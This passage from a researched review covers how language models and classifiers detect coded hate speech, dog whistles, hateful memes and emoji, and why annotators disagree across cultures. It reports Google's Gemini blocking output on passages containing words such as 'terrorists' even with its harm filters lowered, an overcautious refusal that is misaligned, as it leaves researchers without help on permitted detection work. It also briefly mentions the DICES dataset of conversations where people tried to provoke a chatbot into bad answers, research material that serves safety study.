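| Is a dog whistle present? | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Which words are it? | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| What does it mean? | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The yes-or-no score overstates how well the models recognise dog whistles, because a model could correctly answer that a text contained one and then point to some other provocative phrase. The crowdworkers did worse than the models at every stage, even though they chose terms and definitions from a list of seven options. If a platform trained a classifier on labels from people like them, the classifier would learn to miss most coded language.

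Kruk and colleagues then gave the models more help by supplying the word, its coded meaning and about ten passages that contained it. They asked several times which passages used the coded sense, and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On 124 passages covering 13 dog whistles, GPT-4's precision for coded uses was about 96%.

Kruk and colleagues used this method to build a dataset called Silent Signals. They searched Reddit comments and congressional speeches for the glossary's terms and found about 7 million matches, too many to read by hand. They sampled over 100,000 of these, ran GPT-4 three times on each, and kept 16,550 passages as coded examples, about four-fifths of them from Reddit. When they checked 400 of the examples themselves, precision was 85.3%.

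Some of the errors were codes that the glossary had missed. The glossary lists "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but some Reddit users applied the word to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%. The method also discards coded uses whenever GPT-4 changes its answer. Losing these examples is a reasonable trade-off when building a dataset, but it is a bigger problem for a platform looking for threats.

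Most of the remaining errors involved people talking about a code. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned of fears in the Muslim world that America's campaign against terrorists would become a war against Islam. She evoked the association between Muslims and terrorism to criticise it. GPT-4 was arguably right that the coded meaning was present, but a moderator would be wrong to remove the speech for that reason.

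Google's interface blocked Gemini's output for some passages containing words such as "terrorists" or "groomers", even after Kruk and colleagues had turned down its adjustable harassment and harm filters. A safeguard meant to stop a chatbot from producing hate can therefore also stop it from helping to detect hate.

Codes unrelated to hate allow a cleaner test of this skill, because nobody has to judge harm. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), named after one such code, tests models on reviews from Chinese sites where customers disguise their complaints. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

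Explaining to a model how codes work also seems to help. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) classifies coded expressions by how they hide their meaning, whatever the writer's purpose. Three language models did better on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts with this taxonomy in their prompts than with any of four older taxonomies or with none. The taxonomy also gave the best results on 800 Chinese reviews, without being changed.

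*Cracking the Code* (2025) reports that a short description of the types of code helped models detect implicit hate, but adding further explanation and examples made them flag neutral sentences more often, including one with "xswl", a Chinese abbreviation that means roughly "LOL". This is compatible with the previous finding because the tasks differ. Detailed knowledge of codes helps a model find hidden meanings, but a model prompted to look for hateful codes may start to treat any hidden meaning as hateful.

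### Judging whether the post is harmful

Older classifiers had the opposite problem. In a 2023 test of Perspective API, Mendelsohn and colleagues filled in the target of 237 hateful sentence templates with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle, which produced 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective scored the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic than those with group names, whether the dog whistles were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. Even the sentences with slurs scored lower on average than those with group names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some slurs as words for people.

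Since Perspective predicts readers' reactions, the lower scores may be partly right. A nasty sentence about "cosmopolitans" probably does offend fewer readers than the same sentence about Jews. Perspective will close at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration, so sites that still use Perspective have to find their own replacement.

Language models are the obvious candidates for recognising coded text, and researchers have tested them most thoroughly on antisemitism. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight openly available models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition. Many governments use this definition, but critics dispute it, mainly over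 its examples about Israel.

The best result, an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic tweets, came from Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt that took the model through a series of checks, such as whether the author was being sarcastic, quoting someone or raising awareness. Patel and colleagues ran each tweet 30 times and took the majority answer. Adding the definition's examples to a simple prompt without these checks helped some models and hurt others.

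Patel and colleagues then read 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of the errors, quotations and news reports for 25%, and opinions for 21%. In one sarcastic tweet, the writer pretended to be shocked to learn that George Soros doesn't control all Jews, and the models labelled it antisemitic. They also labelled a fan's tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández antisemitic, because his first name resembles a slur. Some of the other errors are less surprising, because the annotators could look at images, links and replies, while the models were given only the text.

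*Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism* (2025) reports much higher scores. Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested models on about 450 posts, 37% of them antisemitic. Many of the posts required knowledge of coded terms or conspiracy theories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2 all had a weighted F1 above 0.88. Weighted F1 averages the scores for antisemitic and harmless posts according to the number of each. For antisemitic posts alone, F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.89.

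Blue Square Alliance contrasts its results with scores of 0.69 to 0.77 from earlier studies, including the one by Patel and colleagues. The comparison is weak because the posts and some of the metrics differ. Blue Square Alliance left out replies and posts that depended on recent events, which removed many of the posts that are hard to judge because context is missing. Its researchers also labelled the posts and wrote the models' instructions from the same scheme, which included a rule to treat genuinely ambiguous posts as harmless. This fairly tests whether a model can follow a platform's policy, and the results are encouraging, but they don't establish how well the model would do on an ordinary day's posts.

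Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, used reports of incidents rather than posts. GPT-4o recognised more than 90% of the antisemitic incidents and wrongly flagged none of the invented reports about harmless events, but this task was easy because the harmless events were things like Passover meals and folk dance classes. Sorting the incidents by type was harder, and definitions helped with some types. GPT-4o's F1 for historical antisemitism, which includes old stereotypes and conspiracy theories, rose from 0.62 to 0.75 when the prompt defined each type. Definitions did little for physical assaults, which GPT-4o already recognised well.

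The newest results come from *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (September 2026). Google's Gemma 4 31B reached an F1 of 0.83 on antisemitic German posts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B reached 0.81. Both are mid-sized models that a platform could run on its own machines. Adding the name of the account or channel generally improved the results of older models. Henderson and McCready's theory would predict this, since even a username can reveal something about the speaker's persona.

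These scores suggest that models have improved since 2023, although no two studies used the same posts. Most of the models tested were smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, which probably do better. Each of the newer tests mixes coded and open antisemitism, so the scores don't show whether models have improved on coded posts in particular.

### Hostile arguments without code words

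*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) separated the two by rewriting the same hostile views in less and less obvious ways. It started with 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets and used a language model to turn each view into a reasonable-sounding argument. In the paper's example, one sentence states that groups that increase crime harm the community, and another states that a certain group increases crime in the town. Readers have to conclude for themselves that the town should expel the group. This closely resembles Khoo's account of how "inner city" works.

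A second version of each argument replaced the group's name with a coded reference. A third turned it into a social media post full of disclaimers and insinuation. Su and colleagues ran all the versions through 12 systems, including GPT-5-mini and a small version of Llama Guard. Three annotators also checked 500 examples of each rewritten version to see whether a reader could infer the hostile view from the text:

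| | Average detection | GPT-5-mini | Llama Guard 3 1B | Valid according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% | 71.2% | n/a |
| Argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 16.5% | 85% |
| Argument with coded group name | 32.9% | 49.4% | 5.2% | 76% |
| Insinuating post | 21.2% | 49.8% | 0.6% | 64% |

Annotators found the hostile view in only 64% of the insinuating posts (last column), so a good classifier shouldn't flag all of them. GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is therefore less of a failure than it first appears, but Llama Guard's 0.6% is still a failure.

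The main test also contained no harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This makes it hard to tell whether a high-scoring system recognised harmful posts or flagged posts too readily. Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, detected 27.7% of the plain arguments but 70.8% of those with coded group names. It may have recognised the codes or reacted to the odd wording.

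Su and colleagues also added the unstated premise to the insinuating posts, for example that the group harms the community. A small Qwen model's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models fail mainly because they don't reconstruct the reasoning. That is plausible, but the added premise is itself openly hostile to the group, so the result mostly confirms that the model recognises explicit hostility.

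A more basic objection to treating these misses as errors is that Su and colleagues designed the rewritten posts to comply with typical platform rules, which forbid slurs and threats but allow people to argue about crime or immigration. Detection was worst for posts about politics and social class, where hostile arguments look most like ordinary debate. Someone might sincerely believe the claim about crime, and it might be true of a particular town. A platform could still restrict such arguments, but that would be a new rule about acceptable opinions, and improving the classifier wouldn't settle whether to adopt it.

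### The same word in different places

How often people use a word in its coded sense matters as much as the quality of the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of coded uses and wrongly flags 5% of literal ones. On a general news site, 2% of the uses of a certain word are coded, while on an extremist forum 60% are. For 10,000 uses in each place, the results are:

| | News site | Extremist forum |
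|---|---|---|
| Coded uses | 200 | 6,000 |
| Coded uses caught | 180 | 5,400 |
| Literal uses | 9,800 | 4,000 |
| Literal uses wrongly flagged | 490 | 200 |
| Precision | 180 ÷ 670 = 27% | 5,400 ÷ 5,600 = 96% |

The detector is equally good in both places, but nearly three-quarters of its flags on the news site are wrong. Deleting every flagged post would be reasonable on the forum, if the platform's rules forbid the coded use, and indefensible on the news site. In general, if b is the share of uses that are coded, r the share of coded uses caught and f the share of literal uses wrongly flagged:

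Precision = b × r ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

This detector would reach 90% precision only if at least a third of all uses were coded. To reach that precision on the news site, a better detector would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of literal uses while still catching 90% of coded ones.

The invented detector is close to a real one. In the test by Blue Square Alliance, the best setting of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 88% and a precision of 91%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless posts. With the same error rates, its F1 for antisemitic posts would fall from 0.89 to 0.83 if 17% of posts were antisemitic, as in the tweets that Patel and colleagues used, and to 0.40 if only 2% were. The share of antisemitic posts can therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference between the two studies.

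A lower share of coded passages could also explain why precision in Silent Signals fell from about 96% in the small test to 85% in the full dataset. If half the passages in the small test were coded, but only about a fifth of those in the larger sample, precision would be expected to fall by about that much even if GPT-4 had got no worse at reading them.

To use these calculations, a platform has to know how common the coded use is in each place. It can estimate this by having people who know the code read a random sample of posts that contain the word. Sampling only posts that the detector flagged or users reported would make the coded use look far more common than it is. The platform also has to check the detector's error rates in each place. Literal uses on an extremist forum may resemble coded ones more closely than literal uses on a news site do, and the detector would then wrongly flag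 more than 5% of them.

Even on the forum, the detector flags 200 of the 4,000 literal uses, and some of the 5,400 coded uses it correctly detects may come from people arguing against the forum's regulars. Its precision for harm may therefore be lower than its precision for coded meaning. A platform that automatically removes the flagged posts would still need a way for critics who quoted the code to get their posts restored.

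## Memes and emoji

A meme can be hateful even when its picture and caption are each harmless. *KID* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one that shows smiling women in a kitchen with a caption about their "natural habitat". The phrase is familiar from wildlife documentaries, but combined with the picture it implies that women belong in the kitchen. A system that scored the picture and caption separately would flag neither.

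Most readers can make that connection because the stereotype is common. Other memes depend on a film, a news event or an earlier meme that only part of the audience knows. Another example from Li and colleagues is a picture of a bottle of Corona beer with a caption that plays on the name of the coronavirus, a joke that would have made no sense before 2020. A platform can at least search for a coded word, but the hidden meaning in these memes comes from the connection between picture and caption, so there may be no single item to search for.

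### The Hateful Memes Challenge

In 2020 a team at Facebook AI published 10,000 memes that were meant to test whether a system could consider picture and caption together. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, explain the design with a meme that is merely mean, a photograph of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". For each hateful meme, annotators tried to find the smallest change to the picture, and the smallest change to the caption, that would make it harmless:

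| Picture | Caption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A system that uses only captions has to classify the first two memes the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. A system that uses only pictures has the same problem with the two skunk memes. The matched versions also discourage a common shortcut, in which a model learns that words such as "black" or "white" usually appear in hateful memes and then flags every meme that contains them.

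Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. They then excluded memes in languages other than English, memes with slurs, and memes that broke other rules, such as those against nudity, which left about 46,000. To avoid copyright problems, they rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photographs and discarded any they couldn't rebuild without changing the meaning. Annotators with four hours of training rated the rebuilt memes against a written definition of hate speech. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68, which Kiela and colleagues call moderate.

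Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A different set of trained annotators got 84.7% right. The best model got 69.5% right, compared with 62.8% for a model given only the captions and 52.7% for one given only the pictures.

The competition that followed drew 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry. The organisers made the final test harder. Its 2,000 new memes included harmless versions chosen because VisualBERT, one of the stronger models of the time, had misjudged them (*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, 2020).

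The matched versions introduced another shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that annotators made most of the hateful memes harmless just by writing a caption that described the picture, as in the second skunk meme. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning that plain descriptions are harmless, without understanding any of the insults.

The stock photographs are a bigger limitation for coded language. A meme that relied on a particular film scene or a well-known earlier meme often had no suitable replacement photograph, so it probably dropped out. The remaining memes mostly tested connections that an ordinary English-speaking adult could make after a short training course. Someone could do very well on them and still miss a meme intended for regulars of an extremist forum.

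### What current models can do

On the 2020 memes, the best systems now match the annotators. The newer results below are for vision-language models, which process images and text together. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini in *FBHM*. Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained in *Learn Before You Judge*.

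| | Accuracy on the 2020 memes |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| Best model in 2020 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, no examples | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a few examples | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no training on memes | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by Xu and colleagues | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by Li and colleagues | 85.4% |

Gemini gained 15 points from a few examples. The examples can't have taught it much about the world, so they probably helped mainly by showing where these annotators drew the line between hateful and merely offensive. The memes have also been public for six years, so newer models may have seen some of them during training.

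Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to new memes by making 500, each in ten versions that differed only in the group mentioned, such as Muslims, women or immigrants. GPT-5-mini's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, was 73.6 out of 100 on the 2020 memes and 50.2 on the new ones. It classified 58% of the new test memes correctly, compared with the 67% it would have got right by calling every meme hateful.

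Models often missed hatred that took the form of irony, fake praise or fake compassion. They also flagged memes that opposed hatred, apparently because those memes put hostile words next to a group's name. Unusual lettering caused both kinds of error.

The makers designed these memes to expose weaknesses, so the memes can't show how often a model would fail on a real platform. The makers also kept only memes they thought would work for all ten groups. That probably excluded many that depend on a stereotype about one group, as the kitchen meme does, so the test may have left out some of the most heavily coded material.

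Bhaskar and colleagues raised the macro-F1 of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 46.0 to 72.8 by using 500 of the new memes to adjust its internal activity. On the 2020 memes, the same method raised it by only 1.5 points. The model had presumably learned more about the new collection than about hateful memes in general.

Larger models have had mixed results too. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) asked four leading models from spring 2026 which of 354 memes about COVID-19 were harmful, a broader category than hateful. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. A much smaller specialist model trained on memes from the same collection reached 88.0%. Li and colleagues count 124 harmful memes in this test set, so a system that labeled every meme harmless would have scored 65%.

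The prompt defined harmful content as anything that causes or could cause harm, and it allowed only a 0 or a 1 as the answer. A platform would give a model a much more detailed policy. The specialist had also learned from thousands of examples what the annotators counted as harmful, while the general models had to guess. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 barely understands memes. The specialist is clearly cheaper, though, since Gemini used nearly 1,400 tokens (word fragments) per meme, which would be expensive across billions of posts.

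### Whether context and background knowledge help

People usually see a meme with the post it came in, and the post can change what the meme means. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, collected 2,455 memes with their posts from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. One of the memes looks normal by itself but mocks people's health when read with its post.

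Adding the post made GPT-4o and Gemini 3 more likely to flag memes. GPT-4o found 89% of the hateful memes instead of 80%, but its precision fell from 94% to 84%, and its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3 had been flagging too few memes, so its accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 86%.

Context may still be useful. A model that judges 90% of the memes correctly without seeing the posts evidently doesn't need them for most of this collection. But models drafted the labels before people checked them, and Xing and colleagues dropped the memes that remained ambiguous, which may well be the ones for which the post matters most.

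Language made a larger difference. Even with the posts, Gemini 3 found only 17% of the hateful memes from Weibo, though every meme it flagged there was hateful. Wang, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, found that translating memes into English first made detection worse. Prompts in the meme's own language helped, and so did a single worked example.

A platform can also supply the missing background directly. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each meme and insert short notes about the things it showed. A note on Pepe the Frog, for example, might explain that far-right groups often use the character. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then judged the meme with the notes in front of it. Accuracy depended on the number of notes:

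| Notes per meme | 2020 memes | Bengali memes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 76.1% |
| 1 | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 89.7% |

For the 2020 memes, adding two notes corrected about 20 verdicts in 1,000, but almost all of that gain disappeared with five, probably because the extra notes were irrelevant. Results on the Bengali memes improved by 14 points with a single note, which fits the idea that background helps most where a model has the least knowledge. Notes worked better next to the things they explained than in a glossary at the end.

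However, some of the notes included interpretation by Gemini, the larger model, as well as background. The note for the kitchen meme describes "natural habitat" as a dehumanising metaphor, which is close to giving the answer. With a few examples, Gemini could judge the Bengali memes with 85% accuracy by itself. The experiment therefore makes a good case for using a large model to explain memes to a small one, but it is weaker evidence that facts alone would be enough.

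The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' training method. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on explanations based on Wikipedia articles, then trained it to judge whether memes were hateful. The first stage raised the final accuracy from 80.4% to 83.5%. But the system that wrote the explanations already had each meme's label, and the first stage also taught the model those labels, so the gain can't be attributed to background knowledge alone.

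The explanations may still be useful to moderators. Three graduate students rated the soundness of the model's explanations at 2.1 out of 5 before training and 3.7 afterwards. A reviewer who has never seen a meme's source could check such an explanation much faster than they could work out the reference without one.

### The monkey emoji decision

Emoji can be as ambiguous as memes. On 10 February 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on two posts from May 2025 that used the monkey emoji to refer to Black people. The board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta's systems and staff missed the posts.

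The first post was a Facebook video from Brazil. It showed a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text added to the video labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji.

The second was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland. The video's maker had seen teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman in the street, and called on people to reject racism. The commenter disagreed, hoped the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, using an emoji in place of the word "monkeys". Laughing and praying emojis followed.

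| | Brazilian post | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Judged it non-violating | Could not confidently identify the language as English, so took no action |
| User reports | 12 people reported it, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review | 62 people reported it, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review |
| Appeal by those who reported it | Human review left it up | Human review left it up |
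| After the Board chose the case | Meta removed it in July 2025 | Meta removed it in July 2025 |

A fault in Meta's translation and routing tools had also sent the Brazilian post to an initial reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta has since fixed the fault. It blamed the other human errors on ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and misapplied emoji guidance. Meta now uses language models for second opinions, mainly on content already flagged for removal, but it didn't use them in either case.

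The codes in these failures were already known. Meta's public rules list comparing Black people to apes as an example of dehumanising speech, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible way to make that comparison. Anyone who read the Irish comment with the video should have understood it easily. A language check stopped the classifier before it could assess the emoji's meaning.

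The Brazilian post is harder to interpret because a viewer has to notice that the two clubs compete for young Brazilian players, as the men compete for the monkey, and then conclude that the monkey stands for the players. A fan could have chosen the scene because it shows two people fighting over something, and the emoji could refer to the animal in the film. The Board relied on a long record of abuse comparing Black footballers to monkeys, including Vinícius Júnior of Real Madrid. Its interpretation is reasonable, but a reviewer who didn't follow football would have had little reason to reach it. The Board nevertheless called both violations clear and thought a label or warning screen would have been too weak a response.

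Banning the monkey emoji wouldn't work. The Board examined the 150 public posts containing it that drew the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. People mostly used it with videos of monkeys, memes and light-hearted pranks. In discussions of Black people, some used it as an insult, some used it to describe or condemn racism, and some, who appeared to be Black, used it to joke or refer to themselves.

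Among posts about football, many used the emoji to dehumanise players, and fewer discussed or condemned the abuse. The same detector would therefore have much higher precision on football posts than on the platform as a whole. The Board's sample probably understates the abuse, though, because popular posts don't reliably reflect what people write in comments. An earlier study by the English footballers' union and the data company Signify found that emojis made up 29% of the racist abuse in tweets sent to players in 2020.

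The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should audit the data it uses to train its hate speech classifiers, and regularly add examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses.
- It should coordinate its existing measures against hateful campaigns, so that they also protect people whom a campaign targets without naming them.
- It should actively monitor hateful uses of emojis before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup.

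The Board also repeated an older recommendation that Meta give users a chance to reconsider a post that may break the rules.

Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) lists the first and third recommendations as "Implementing in Full" and the second as "Work Meta Already Does". For the World Cup, Meta promised dedicated working groups and, where needed, searches for hateful content before anyone reported it.

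"In full" overstates Meta's response to the first recommendation. The Board wanted detailed results from an audit and a list of the resulting improvements. Meta replied that its training data already includes hateful emojis and generally changes daily, and that it would consider how to share "relevant insights" with the Board in confidence. Daily updates from user reports are useful, but unlike an audit, they don't reveal whether the data has gaps in particular languages.

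### How memes change

Meta also committed to acting on identical copies of the Brazilian post that appeared in the same context, where technically possible. But people alter memes as they pass them on, and the Brazilian post was itself altered from a comedy scene. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, calls tactics that avoid detection "malign creativity". The Oversight Board quotes the center's definition, which includes "iterative, context-based visual and textual memes".

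A very small edit can change whether a meme is judged harmful. Sharma and Patil assembled 9,895 memes and, for each one, recorded a minimal change that would flip its label. In one harmless meme, Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* gazes at a roll of toilet paper above the words "My precious!" If a swastika replaced the roll, the meme would express love for a Nazi symbol. In another, the caption "shoot them" is harmless because the boys in the picture are holding video game controllers.

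The decisive detail was in the text for 76% of the memes, in the image for 19%, and in both for 5%. The pictures still matter, because a new caption is also enough to make the skunk meme harmless. GPT-5.5 proposed the changes before other models and human reviewers checked them, so the percentages may partly reflect which edits are easiest for a language model to generate.

A new meme that resembles a known hateful one is worth reviewing, but the resemblance alone doesn't justify deleting it, because two nearly identical memes can have opposite meanings. Checking for resemblance also misses memes that repeat the same insult with a different picture and different words.

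After people have altered a picture enough times, it can acquire a meaning that viewers can't work out from any single version. Pepe the Frog began as a comic-strip character, and people still post him innocently. A viewer who has mostly seen him in far-right memes may find a new version threatening even if it contains no hostile words. As with a coded phrase, whether that viewer is right depends on who posted it.

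Hateful formats can also move from one group to another, as the ten versions of each meme by Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate. Specialist classifiers perform poorly when the target changes. Sharma and Patil trained four on memes about LGBTQ+ people and then tested them on the 2020 memes, which attack many different groups. The classifiers' accuracy was between 55% and 61%, when guessing would have given about 50%. Different labelling standards may explain part of the drop, but a platform that trained such a classifier on last year's hateful memes shouldn't assume it will recognise the same joke about another group.

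## Why annotators disagree, within and across cultures

Because a classifier learns from its annotators' labels, it also learns to miss the codes they didn't know.

Suppose that one reader in 20 knows a certain dog whistle. A company shows each post to three randomly chosen annotators and keeps the majority's answer. The probability that at least two of them recognise the code is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

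The majority therefore recognises the code in 0.7% of posts. Using five annotators instead of three lowers the figure to 0.1%, because a majority vote amplifies whichever view is more common. If 80% of readers knew the code, a majority of three would recognise it 90% of the time.

There is a 14% chance that at least one of the three annotators recognises the code and correctly warns the company, but the other two nearly always outvote that annotator.

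### What kappa measures

Kappa compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each flags posts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two annotators each flag 5% of posts, but never the same ones, they disagree about 10% of posts and agree about the other 90%. If they each flagged 5% at random, they would both flag 0.25% of posts (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

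Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels. Both have roughly the same scale.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts, including 100 open insults and 100 hostile posts written in a code neither annotator knows. Both flag the insults and label everything else harmless, so kappa is 1, but the training data contains 100 hostile posts labeled harmless.

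### The same posts in different countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hate or not hate. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered 600 from Reddit and YouTube comments in the other four countries. Of the 1,061 annotators, five from each country labelled each post, and their majority view became the country's label.

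The label was the same in all five countries for 56.2% of the posts, and in four of the five for another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. When Lee and colleagues ignored country and repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels for each post, the groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only two points more than the average pair of countries. The seven-point gap for Singapore and South Africa is far too large to be chance, but people within each country also disagreed a great deal, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Lee and colleagues may have widened the national differences by telling annotators to consider how people of their nationality would see each post.

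In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 within a region and between 0.09 and 0.11 between one region and the rest. Within sub-Saharan Africa and within North America, people agreed with each other about a third more than they agreed with people from other regions, while in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) there was no difference.

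These figures are so low partly because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement. Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. For example, one commenter complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found the comment offensive, but most raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian region did not.

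*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. In one part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers discarded the work of 19 of them as careless, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

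A difference between countries might come from differences in the annotators' age or ethnicity. In the five-country study, 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets, including the three above, that recorded both where annotators came from and their basic demographics. They tested whether an annotator's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history, helped predict the annotator's judgements after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

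It did in six of the eight datasets, but adding cultural zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average. A company that recruited one annotator from each zone would therefore still miss most of the variety in people's judgements.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how often a narrow pool of raters would miss content that another group considers unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by whether people's values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression more. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to one such item, an angry comment about the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular,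 self-expressive countries did. In the DICES conversations, only Indian raters objected in 107 of the 130 sensitive cases, and only American raters objected in the other 23.

The 10% is a loose estimate. The method accepts groups as small as three raters and requires a probability of just over 50%. If two groups of three raters all had the same one-in-three chance of calling an item unsafe, about 19% of items would qualify by chance. Most items had many more raters, so chance can't explain all of the 10%. But with a stricter threshold of 70%, the estimate falls to about 3%.

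The five-country study, D3CODE and DICES all used English text. For other languages, there is often much less information about how reliable the labels are. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 safety datasets. Agreement figures were most often missing for the language with the fewest resources, and some datasets gave a single figure for all their languages. Some dataset makers had a good reason for these gaps, such as not wanting to expose more annotators to abuse, but a developer who relies on such a dataset still can't tell whether its Hausa labels are reliable.

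Some of the text that dataset makers presented as native writing was machine-translated English. A classifier trained on such a dataset can't learn much about Hausa codes, however carefully people label the data, because the codes in it come from English speakers. Onuoha and colleagues found serious hate-speech datasets by and for African-language speakers, so the problem is fixable. But when a model is said to have passed safety tests in a dozen languages, the test for one of them may be a few hundred translated prompts that a single person checked.

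### When annotators lack the background

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons: some don't know what a post refers to, their values differ, and they interpret the instructions differently. Only the first kind of disagreement has a right answer that more context could supply.

The five-country study has the most direct evidence of missing knowledge because its annotators could answer "I don't know". This is how often they did so, by the origin of the 600 newly collected posts:

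| Annotators | Australian posts | British posts | Singaporean posts | South African posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.8% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| British | 7.5% | 5.0% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Singaporean | 5.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| South African | 8.4% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
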